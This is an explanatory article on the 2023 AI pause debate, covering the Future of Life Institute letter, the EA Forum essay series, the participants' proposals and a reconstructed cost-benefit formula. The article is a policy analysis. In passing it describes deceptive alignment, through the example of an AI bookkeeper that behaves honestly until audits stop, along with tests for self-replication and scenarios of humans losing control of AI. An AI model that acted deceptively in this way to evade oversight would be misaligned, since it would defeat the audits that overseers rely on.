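# The 2023 AI Pause Debate: How Beliefs About Alignment Shaped Positions on Pausing

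## The March 2023 letter and the September 2023 debate

The 2023 AI pause debate was about whether developers should temporarily or permanently stop training AI systems more powerful than the ones they already had. It became public in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, called for a halt of at least six months. In September, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, an online discussion board for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, ran a series of essays on the same question.

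The September essays are worth examining because the writers had so much in common. They took seriously the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many had signed the March letter, yet they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. A disagreement about pausing is easy to explain when only one side fears AI, but here both sides did, so the explanation must lie in their other beliefs.

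Most participants used "pause" to mean a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The proposals differed widely on who would halt, for how long, and what conditions would end the pause.

### What the letter asked for

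In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. The Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the Institute said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) noted when the letter came out that the Institute had not explained how anyone would verify a pause.

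The letter's main argument was that labs were racing to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that nobody was planning for the consequences with nearly enough care. The Institute asked whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and build minds that might one day replace us. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. It also cited a recent statement by OpenAI that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. The Institute agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

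The letter proposed an enormous amount of work for a six-month pause. Labs and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers were to help policymakers set up new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, an auditing system, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to handle the economic and political disruption from AI.

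Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and described the pause as a way to channel political will towards them. Most of the FAQ narrowed the request. The Institute wanted the pause to apply to the "very small pool of actors" able to train something beyond GPT-4. It was not asking for a ban on AI research and development in general, or for anyone to withdraw products already on the market. To the complaint that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, it replied that the total computation in a training run is a fair proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above a set threshold.

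It also addressed the worry that other countries would catch up, answering that six months is too short for that. This is reasonable for a six-month pause, but it does not fit well with the admission about governance, because a pause long enough for governments to build all those institutions might also be long enough for rivals to catch up. As a precedent, the Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists who had halted certain experiments agreed on rules for resuming them safely.

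The first press reports, on 29 March, gave a little over 1,100 signatures. The count had reached 27,565 by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute's counter stood at 31,810 in 2026, so nearly nine in ten signatures came in the first six weeks. Anyone could sign through a web form, and after the letter leaked ahead of its embargo, some people maliciously added names that were not their own. The Institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) later described the signatories, generously, as more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders".

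Signing the letter did not commit anyone to its reasoning either. Institute staff had drafted the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and everyone else first saw it when asked to sign.

No lab paused. Within days of the letter, Google's chief executive had declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). A year later, the Institute's executive director wrote that if anything the companies had sped up (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one.

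### The debate on the EA Forum

On 8 September 2023 Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced a debate series on the Forum. He asked whether to *push* for a pause, which is slightly different from asking whether a pause would be good. Someone can think a perfect pause desirable and still oppose campaigning for one because they expect real governments to deliver something worse. In his introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week* (2023), West described the format as loosely inspired by Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited writers answer one another's essays. Three essays would open the series on 16 September: an overview of what a pause would involve, a case against it, and a concrete set of policies. One essay would then appear each day, with participants and readers commenting underneath.

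Eleven people agreed to take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and nine published. The dates and comment counts below come from *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the EA Forum's index of the series.

| Participant | Affiliation at the time | First essay | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Manheim | ALTER, an Israeli research and advocacy group | 16 September | 14 (two essays) |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI, which builds and studies open AI models | 16 September | 167 |
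| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group | 16 September | 15 |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI | 17 September | 9 |
| Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment nonprofit | 18 September | 11 |
| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI trends | 19 September | 73 |
| Holly Elmore | Advocate for an AI pause | 20 September | 58 |
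| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | 21 September | 16 |
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab | 25 September | 42 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research, an AI safety lab | None | |
| Anonymous professor | Undisclosed university | None | |

West had also arranged for Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, to summarize the debate at the end. His summary, *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), appeared on the Forum on 10 October. He sorted the participants' views into five groups, from no pause at all to a total stop, and made two observations about the debate itself.

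Alexander wrote that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. He described the letter as a compromise so diluted that people signed it to show support for some other, similar position. Most people expected labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. When it ended, everyone would be back where they started, or slightly worse off.

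The participants' own words support him. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, wanted a binding international moratorium and called a voluntary six-month halt "more like a distraction" than a serious proposal, though he credited it with widening what people were willing to discuss. Elmore, who was leading street protests for a pause, wrote to Alexander that campaigners like her mostly wanted a long one. So the 30,000 signatures are not a count of support for any position in the September debate.

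Alexander also complained that the debate contained very little debating: "Most people posted their manifesto and went home." He made an exception for the thread under Belrose's essay, which, according to the index, holds about two fifths of all the comments on the nine participants' essays. He was a bit hard on the rest. Bensinger's whole contribution, *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), was a reply to another participant, and Manheim posted a second essay on 22 September that listed what the others had changed his mind about. Still, the complaint is mostly fair. Readers can learn what an author thinks, and often why, from an essay written before the objections arrive, but they can seldom learn what would have changed the author's mind.

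### The ideas the debaters relied on

**Alignment** means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) used alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what the boss wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, botch the job, or fall for a con artist on the phone and still be aligned, because alignment depends on what the assistant is trying to do. Belrose therefore classified "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a chatbot into saying something harmful, as failures of robustness (a system's resistance to manipulation) rather than of alignment.

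**Deceptive alignment** occurs when an AI has other goals but behaves well in training because it benefits from doing so. For example, trainers might correct an AI bookkeeper every time it diverts money. The AI might come to value honest accounts, or it might end up with a quite different goal and learn that honest accounts get it through audits. In the second case, it would behave exactly like an honest bookkeeper until the audits stopped, then start diverting money. People who think this is a realistic possibility will be much less reassured by a long record of good behaviour than people who don't.

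A **compute overhang** is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Chips keep improving even if nobody may train a bigger model on them. Belrose reckoned that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate a lab coming out of a ten-year pause could buy sixteen times as much for the same money, and could spend the whole gain on its very next model. After a six-month pause the same arithmetic gives a gain of about 15 percent, so the length of the pause matters a lot to how frightening this is. (Some writers call it a "hardware overhang".)

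The jump is frightening because it might cause a **fast takeoff**, a rise in AI capability so quick that people cannot test and correct each system before the next one arrives. If each model is only modestly stronger than the last, engineers can fix one model's faults in the next and use older, well-tested models to help check the new one. In a fast takeoff they lose that chance. Belrose cited Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who compared building safe AI to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Soares and Belrose disagreed about most things, but both thought a fast takeoff would be very dangerous.

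Last, a **crux** is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's position. Suppose someone says they oppose a pause because China would pull ahead, and China then credibly agrees to stop too. The belief about China was a crux if the person now supports a pause, but not if they still oppose it for another reason, however sincerely they held the belief. People can't always tell which of their reasons are cruxes, which makes it more regrettable that the debaters engaged each other so little.

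### Manheim's claim

Manheim's second essay, posted on 22 September, ended with his lessons from the debate, which Alexander reproduced at length. Manheim had been surprised to meet people who thought AI systems would be aligned more or less by default, without enforced safety measures. Thanks to Belrose, he had also concluded that the participants differed far more in their predictions than in their values. "Those optimistic about alignment are against pausing", he wrote, while the pessimists were in most cases open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Optimists in this sense think alignment will probably succeed on the present course, and pessimists think it will probably fail.

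Manheim found this heartening, since evidence can settle disagreements about predictions in a way it can't settle disagreements about values. But he was one participant describing a small group that West had hand-picked, and he formed this impression within a week of the opening essays. He also complained that many opponents of a pause were opposing something different from what its supporters had in mind, which makes it harder to match beliefs to positions. Still, his claim that people's beliefs about alignment predicted their positions on pausing is specific enough to check against what the debaters wrote.

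## The positions on pausing, from no pause to a full stop

To check Manheim's claim, it helps to know what each participant wanted. This is hard to tell because they used the word "pause" for policies that had little in common.

They did share some assumptions about how a pause would work. As *Pause For Thought* described it, participating governments would ban new "frontier" models, perhaps those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal or face lighter regulation. Governments would monitor high-performance chips to catch violators at home. To hold back countries that refused to join, they would deny them those chips and apply the kind of diplomatic pressure that supports nuclear treaties.

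### Alexander's five categories

Under Alexander's simple pause, AI companies would stop now and start again after six months or some longer fixed period, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. This is roughly what the March letter asked for.

A surgical pause is also fairly short, but its timing depends on the technology. It begins just before somebody builds dangerous AI and lasts as long as the leading developers can wait without losing their lead. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander imagined the West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind, in which case the pause should last just under two years. A single leading lab could do this without any law or treaty by using its lead time for safety work, and OpenAI had promised something similar. However, nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is. Supporters recommend very conservative guesses about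 both.

A regulatory pause lasts until governments have a regulator that can inspect new frontier models for signs of danger. The regulator then decides which models may go ahead. A total stop, or full stop, is a worldwide halt with no set end date. It lasts until people have strong reason to think they can build advanced AI safely. Alexander could imagine a total stop delaying advanced AI by a few decades. His last category is no pause.

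This is a useful first classification, but several people don't fit well in the categories he gave them, and he left Barnett and Pope uncategorized. It also omits a group that Manheim was surprised to discover during the debate, who wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons.

### Regulators first, then a halt

Alexander filed Manheim and Larsen under the regulatory pause, but neither of them asked for an immediate general halt to training.

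Manheim wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, because the criteria were unclear, the necessary countries had not agreed, and nobody had a reasonable way to monitor compliance. But he wanted governments to set up oversight immediately. He said they should require anyone developing or deploying a system larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to register it, along with its training data, intended uses and expected abilities. They should also enforce existing laws that apply to AI, such as those against market manipulation and incitement to violence, and make clear who is responsible when somebody uses a model to break them.

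To bring about the halt, Manheim wanted every country to immediately pass a law that would take effect in 2025. From then on, nobody could train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. If no such body existed by 2025, the law would ban all larger systems until one did. Regulators would sort future models into those that nobody may build, those that need approval and those that anyone can release. A ban on a dangerous type of model would have no expiry date, but regulators could relax it once safety experts agreed that the type was safe enough. Nobody would have to withdraw existing models.

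Larsen said even more plainly, "I am not advocating for a pause right now." He wanted the US government to be able to foresee dangerous AI and stop its development. Developers would need a licence for the most advanced systems, while systems such as weather models and self-driving software could be cleared through a fast-track form. Because no single measure reliably identifies dangerous systems, the regulator would use several, including computing power, the cost of the training run and predicted abilities, and would revise them as the field changed. In an emergency, it could order one developer to stop or halt all potentially dangerous development, with the President and eventually Congress confirming the decision. Ideally, that halt would last until there were strong arguments that the systems were safe.

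For the rest of the world, Larsen sketched a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. It would limit how much computing power anyone could hold without monitoring. The limit would have to keep falling, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous system. Larsen estimated that the amount needed falls by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, so the limit would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to keep pace.

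### Bensinger's full stop and Elmore's long pause

Bensinger came closest to wanting AI development to stop. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, he wanted a long pause on large training runs and agreed with Manheim that countries should negotiate the halt together. He considered a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea" that did not go nearly far enough. He said his view of the risk was similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

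Bensinger preferred almost any proposal that would really halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI to the status quo. He wanted to use the time to build up a field of alignment research and develop less opaque kinds of AI, but he set no test for whether those efforts had succeeded.

Elmore defined her pause as a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed, with the burden on companies to prove that it is. She wanted it to start as soon as possible, and argued that it should leave a margin of safety because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. She deliberately left the details to legislators, since she thought campaigners should supply the aims of the law and let others draft it. She focused on how to achieve a pause through protests, public writing and pressure on politicians from their voters. She cited an August 2023 poll in which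 58 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause, which is a much milder policy than hers.

Alexander treated the full stop as the background to Elmore's essay, and she objected to how he had divided the positions. She wrote to him that he had taken the distinction between a "mere pause" and a regulatory one too much from the opponents. She had in mind a long pause in which alignment research might work, governments might put effective regulations in place, or people would at least not die if alignment proved impossible.

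I think of that as one policy with several possible endings, and Alexander's scheme splits it up.

The pause would end like a regulatory pause if the regulations proved good enough, or continue as a full stop if alignment never worked, and nobody needs to know in advance which will happen.

### Pausing when tests show danger

The anonymous researcher from a major AI lab wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model reached a set level of danger in tests. The evaluation group ARC Evals, for example, tested whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Regulations might require a developer to stop once its model could do, say, 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability. The developer could resume after giving enough evidence that the risk would not arise. Each model would be tested after training, so developers would not need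 to stop in 2023.

Alexander used this proposal to illustrate the surgical pause. The two pauses start in similar circumstances, and both appeal to people who expect safety research to go better with stronger models. But a surgical pause ends when the leader's advantage runs out, even if the model is still dangerous, whereas the researcher's pause lasts until the developer has dealt with the danger.

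The researcher opposed public campaigning for an unconditional pause. Yet the researcher tentatively ranked a permanent worldwide halt, covering even new training algorithms and chip designs, among the best outcomes if governments could agree to it, but considered it unrealistic. So a preference for a conditional pause can reflect a judgment about what is politically feasible more than a lack of concern about the danger.

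Stein-Perlman thought the value of a pause depended on how high it set the ceiling on computing power. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he gave an example in which powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, from a training run of 10³⁰ operations. (GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵.) He agreed with Belrose that pauses with low ceilings were misguided, but thought a ceiling of 10²⁸ would delay powerful AI without most of the harms she feared. Since nobody knows the real numbers, he suggested that something like a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, doubling every year, would be more robust to mistakes. By 2030 that ceiling would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁸, roughly an eightieth of the run in his example. Developers could keep training larger models throughout, so the proposal is closer to a slowdown than a halt.

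### What the opponents accepted

Belrose opposed both the pause she expected governments to adopt and a successful global one, but she did not oppose all regulation. Asked by a commenter under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* what she would support, she replied that regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities "sounds good to me". She also favoured the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for "foom liability", which would make developers pay for harms linked to runaway AI ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). She was open to the US slowing down other countries, depending on the specifics, and leaned towards letting developers publish their models, with reservations about misuse.

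The anonymous researcher's pause also depends on tests for dangerous capabilities. Belrose's position is therefore closer to the researcher's than the labels suggest. But she did not say that a failed test should halt training, so calling her a supporter of conditional pauses would go too far.

Barnett argued against a long pause but was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief one. As alternatives, he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems, though he found it hard to form a firm opinion without the details. Under Larsen's licensing proposal, a regulator could stop a developer from building a model, whereas a deployment licence only controls what happens to the model afterwards.

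Pope mostly wanted to keep AI from concentrating power in the hands of dictators or corporations. According to *Pause For Thought*, he would support rules that helped small labs catch up with big ones, or that limited uses of AI that centralise power. He would oppose rules that left AI to a few large and supposedly safer companies.

### Responsible scaling policies as a compromise

Two responses in October 2023 favoured responsible scaling policies as an approach that people with these different views might all support. Under such a policy, a developer publicly commits to halt or add safeguards when its models reach set danger levels.

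Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, called these policies "pauses done right". He complained that pause campaigners had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the commitments. Labs would adopt the commitments first, and governments would then make them binding.

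In Hubinger's plan, early tests would mainly check whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. For models that might be able to take over, developers would need to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment. Nobody knew how to do that yet, so he wanted the policies to state explicitly that researchers still had to develop a method. If they hadn't developed one by the time such models were within reach, development would stop until they had. Someone who wanted a full stop could get one by setting conditions essentially impossible to meet.

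In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky supported the same compromise but wanted much more. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause now. Regulation would halt work on making AI more capable in general, on the algorithms that contribute to this, and on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. Work would resume when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk grew. He thought this cycle of small steps and pauses might plausibly last for decades.

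Karnofsky was less sure about the partial pauses he thought campaigning might produce. He guessed that an American law banning training runs above the current level would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on hardware. But he thought an executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration would probably overturn it. He preferred to begin with responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the risk could still agree that certain test results would justify a pause. He said these policies were not enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

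The compromise works because people can agree to stop under certain conditions without agreeing on how likely those conditions are. An optimist who expects the halt never to come can support it, and so can a pessimist who expects it soon. But this postpones the argument until someone has to decide which tests count and what must happen after a failed one.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied to Hubinger that a company deciding for itself when to resume would face the same competitive pressure that drives the race. He wanted outside bodies to decide, without presuming that the pause would be temporary. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to break its commitments if a less careful rival was about to win. Hubinger's plan partly answers these objections, since governments would eventually enforce the rules, but it depends on them stepping in soon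 enough.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Person | Policy | What starts a halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | Monitoring now, then a ban on unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4 | Laws taking effect in 2025 | International approval for particular systems |
| Larsen | US licensing, with emergency powers to halt development | The regulator finds sufficient danger | Strong arguments for safety |
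| Stein-Perlman | A high ceiling on training compute | No general halt; the ceiling applies from the outset | The ceiling rises each year |
| Bensinger | A long multilateral halt to large training runs | As soon as possible | Far better alignment science; no date |
| Elmore | A global halt to frontier development, won through public pressure | As soon as possible | Companies prove it is safe to proceed |
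| Anonymous researcher | A conditional pause in regulation | Results of danger tests | Evidence that the risk will not arise |
| Belrose | Capability-based regulation and liability | No pause | Not applicable |
| Barnett | Deployment licences and liability insurance | No long pause | Not applicable |
| Pope | Limits on centralising uses of AI | No specific pause proposal | Not applicable |
| Karnofsky | Ideally a global halt including hardware; scaling policies as a compromise | Ideally now | Negligible risk from the next step |
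| Hubinger | Scaling policies that governments later enforce | Results of capability tests | Meeting safety conditions |

### The dispute over what "pause" meant

In a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a "giant straw man". He said she had treated a pause as a temporary measure by some countries, while he was proposing stopgap rules that would lead to stronger international regulation. He added that she had had access to the other two opening essays for a week. To show that nobody was defending the kind of pause she criticized, he quoted passages from his own essay, Larsen's and Stein-Perlman's that expressed similar doubts about temporary pauses. He acknowledged that Bensinger might be a partial exception, but noted that Bensinger ideally wanted a full stop.

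No participant was proposing the pause described in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose assumed that some countries would stay out and that chip development would continue, and she worried that governments would lift the pause hastily. She presented this as a forecast of what real governments would do, not as an ideal pause. She replied to Manheim that a stopgap is temporary by definition, and that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that a global agreement will follow.

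Belrose can fairly object to a proposal because she expects it to turn into something worse, but she then needs to show how that particular proposal would go wrong. Her essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, did not discuss Manheim's registration scheme or his international review body. Much of her criticism was directed at calls for a pause from outside the debate. The essay named the March letter and the campaign group PauseAI as examples, and a blog that republished it introduced it as a response to an open letter calling for a pause.

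Manheim's position is also hard to follow. In one reply he wrote that none of the immediate steps he wanted was a pause, but in another he said he had called for action to "regulate and stop larger and more dangerous models immediately".

In a similar argument with Barnett, under Barnett's essay, Manheim said he wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous AI but would allow any system that developers could show to be safe. Barnett answered that he was fine with rules that prevented dangerous AI, if anyone knew how to write them, but that a "moratorium" ordinarily means not building the technology at all until it ends. Manheim insisted that nobody in the discussion, with the partial exception of Bensinger, had in mind the kind of pause in the March letter. Barnett replied that Elmore seemed to, that tens of thousands of people had signed the letter, and that it was reasonable to take their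 words at face value.

Barnett's criticism matched what pause advocates supported better than Belrose's did. He argued against an indefinite pause. Bensinger had endorsed something close to one the day before Barnett's essay appeared, and Elmore used the word "indefinite" herself the day after. A pause with no fixed end date need not last forever, but Barnett doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within decades, so a pause that ended only on proof of safety looked to him much like a ban. Someone who expected that proof sooner could describe the same policy as temporary.

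Some of these disagreements narrowed in discussion. The anonymous researcher thought Manheim wanted an immediate, unconditional pause, and objected that a pause should be conditional. Manheim replied that he had proposed a pause starting in two years, and that making it conditional "seems fine". He thought the researcher's version might stop development sooner, because he expected models to trigger the remaining alarms in less than two years.

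Confusion about which kind of pause people meant continued after the debate. In June 2025 a commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman as thinking a pause would increase the overall risk. Holly Elmore replied in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that Shulman had told her he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate.

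## How a belief about alignment turns into a position on pausing

Manheim claimed that optimists about alignment oppose pausing. One participant said he couldn't see the connection, and his doubt is well founded, even though the claim sounds obvious because people who expect AI to turn out fine have little reason to stop it.

On 16 September, Zach Stein-Perlman commented under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to imply much about whether slowing AI is good or bad. He wanted the debaters to work out the best policy for each level of difficulty instead of having "intractable arguments" about how difficult alignment is.

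Stein-Perlman and Belrose returned to this the next day. Stein-Perlman wrote that if AI safety is probably easy, slowing AI down matters less but could still be a good idea. It wasn't obvious to him "what alignment optimism has to do with the pause debate". Belrose had thought the connection was fairly obvious, since an optimist expects a pause to bring smaller benefits and should therefore give more relative weight to its unintended consequences. Stein-Perlman answered that for an optimist the unintended consequences for alignment are smaller too. He guessed that optimism might still count against a pause if that optimism was "super conditional on smooth progress".

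I think Stein-Perlman and Belrose were each right about a different kind of unintended consequence. If a pause drives AI research towards careless developers, the result is a disaster only if those developers are likely to build something misaligned, so an optimist about alignment worries about it less, as Stein-Perlman said. But if enforcing a pause requires a world government that becomes a permanent tyranny, the result is just as bad even if alignment would have been easy. An optimist expects to gain little from the pause and so has less to weigh against that risk, as Belrose said.

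### A formula for the disagreement

The following formula keeps these two kinds of consequence apart. It is a reconstruction, and neither of them wrote it down:

**net benefit of a pause = r(a − h) − c**

- *r* is the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if nobody pauses.
- *a* is the share of that chance that the pause removes, for example by giving researchers more time.
- *h* is the share that the pause adds, through a compute overhang or by moving work to careless developers.
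- *c* is the cost of everything that doesn't depend on alignment, such as tyranny or the delay of AI's benefits.

This example counts one catastrophe as 100 points, so a 10 percent chance of something equally bad counts as 10 points. Suppose *r* is 10 percent, and a pause would remove half of that risk but add back a fifth of *r*. The pause takes away 5 points and adds 2, for a gain of 3. If its other harms come to 1 point, the net benefit is 2 points.

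Belrose listed likely consequences of both kinds. Illegal labs, a brain drain to countries outside the pause, and a rushed lifting of the ban belong in *h*. War over a rogue data centre belongs mostly in *c*. She also predicted that safety research would need government approval, which would slow it and so reduce *a*.

If *c* is zero, the size of *r* can't change whether a pause is good or bad, as Stein-Perlman argued. A pause that removes more risk than it adds is then worth having at any level of risk, though at 1 percent it hardly matters. If *c* is above zero, the pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh its other drawbacks, so *r* matters in the way Belrose described.

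Another commenter, Aleksi Maunu, asked where the tipping point lies. Maunu presumed that slowing down would be bad if AI were certain to end up with good values, but couldn't tell how much doubt it would take to reverse that. As long as *a* is larger than *h*, the formula gives an answer:

**break-even r = c/(a − h)**

For example, a fairly mild pause might lose 1 point and remove a fifth of the risk on balance, so that *a − h* is 0.2. The break-even risk is then 1 percent divided by 0.2, or 5 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent should oppose this pause, because it gains 0.4 points and loses 1. Someone who puts it at 20 percent should support it, because it gains 4 points and loses 1. These two people agree about everything a pause would do and disagree about the policy only because they disagree about alignment, which is the pattern Manheim thought he saw.

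### Belrose's own numbers

Belrose supplied two of the numbers herself. On 21 September, in an argument with Manheim, she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2 percent. She also gave a "ballpark" chance of 30–40 percent that successful efforts to establish and enforce a global pause would lead to tyranny. Her estimate of *r* was still low in a later essay with Quintin Pope, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

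With these numbers, an enforced global pause would do more harm than good, however successful its safety research. Even if the pause removed all the alignment risk and added none, the benefit would be at most 2 points and the harm at least 30. Belrose ranked the effects in the same order, with tyranny first, the added risk of a fast takeoff second, and "maybe we get net positive alignment research" third.

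She could have been pessimistic about alignment and still opposed a global pause. Suppose she put *r* at 50 percent and thought the pause would remove 40 percent of that risk on balance, so that *a − h* is 0.4. The gain would be 20 points, ten times the most she could have hoped for under her original estimate, but still smaller than the 35-point risk of tyranny at the middle of her range. With these figures, she would need to put the risk of catastrophe above 87.5 percent for the pause's benefit to outweigh the risk of tyranny.

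So pessimism about alignment wouldn't by itself reverse her conclusion. She would also have to expect more from the pause or fear tyranny less.

Manheim objected that the tyranny figure depended on "the efforts" working, which he called badly underspecified. He said it could mean a new international body with military powers that stopped chip production, or a standard treaty with inspections by several parties. Belrose replied that she gave the standard treaty some probability, but thought a pause would very likely need global governance, which was the main way tyranny came about in her model.

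The result depends heavily on the assumed risk of tyranny. If an inspection treaty carried a 5 percent risk of tyranny instead of 35, with *a − h* still at 0.4, the break-even risk would drop from 87.5 percent to 12.5 percent. Many people who worry about AI would have estimates above that level, though Belrose's would still be well below it.

The 30–40 percent figure may also be too high for the formula, which should count only the *extra* chance of tyranny that a pause causes. Belrose gave no figure for the chance of tyranny without a pause. If it were 10 percent, a pause would add only 20–30 percentage points. This is still far more than she could gain at her own estimate of *r*, but it could change the answer for someone with a higher estimate.

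### When pessimism counts against a pause

The term *a* is not necessarily larger than *h*. Belrose expected that an imperfectly implemented pause would probably create an overhang, which would add more risk than the extra alignment research removed. In that case, *a − h* is negative, and every increase in *r* makes the pause look worse. There is no break-even point, because the pause worsens the problem it is meant to solve.

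The table below gives the net benefit, in points, of three imaginary pauses at different levels of alignment risk.

| Pause | r = 2% | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes much risk, high other costs (a − h = 0.4, c = 35) | −34.2 | −31 | −15 | +1 |
| Removes some risk, low other costs (a − h = 0.2, c = 1) | −0.6 | +1 | +9 | +17 |
| Adds more risk than it removes (a − h = −0.2, c = 1) | −1.4 | −3 | −11 | −19 |

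Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90 percent likely should welcome the second pause and strongly oppose the third. The two could look like the same law, but they differ in how well governments enforce it, how they lift it, and what developers do during the pause.

Belrose's case against pausing used both the first and the third kind of argument. After a few days of arguing in the comments, she added a note at the top of her essay saying her opposition was "disjunctive", meaning she had two separate objections. She thought a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals was unlikely to happen, and that it would do more harm than good if it did.

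Each objection concerns a different kind of pause, with its own values of *a*, *h* and *c*. If only some countries pause, the pause doesn't require a world government, so the danger of tyranny is small and her argument depends mainly on *h* being larger than *a*. If the whole world pauses, far less work can move to careless developers, and her argument depends on *c*.

If she became less optimistic about alignment, the higher *r* would therefore strengthen her objection to the partial pause and weaken her objection to the global one. This makes it hard to call alignment optimism the crux of her position.

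Stein-Perlman had said it would be odd for Belrose to discuss overhangs at such length if they weren't a crux for her. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answered that when either of two reasons is enough, one could say that neither is a crux, because the other would still support the conclusion, though he didn't think that description was accurate either. Belrose agreed that she had meant either reason to be enough on its own and could have made that clearer.

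### Beliefs that move together

The examples so far have changed only *r*. Real people's beliefs don't vary one at a time, because the reasons for thinking alignment is hard are often also reasons to doubt that a bit more time will help.

Someone who sees a higher risk can still expect less benefit from a short pause. A moderate pessimist might put the risk at 30 percent and think a six-month pause could remove three tenths of it, a reduction of 9 percentage points. An extreme pessimist might put the risk at 90 percent but think the problem is so hard that the same pause would remove only a twentieth of it, a reduction of 4.5 points. This fits Bensinger's view that a temporary moratorium was a good idea but nowhere near enough. For someone like him, *a* is large only when the pause is long.

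People were making this objection to slowing AI in general. *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists two possibilities, that safety work is of very little use ahead of time and that it goes better just before someone builds the dangerous system. In the first case, delay might be fine but would gain little. In the second, the best strategy might be to get as close as possible to building the system and stop there, and *a* would depend on when the pause happened as well as how long it lasted.

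Later formal models make the same dependence more precise. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled an AI lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research. In his main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, a number he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to bring it below a set ceiling.

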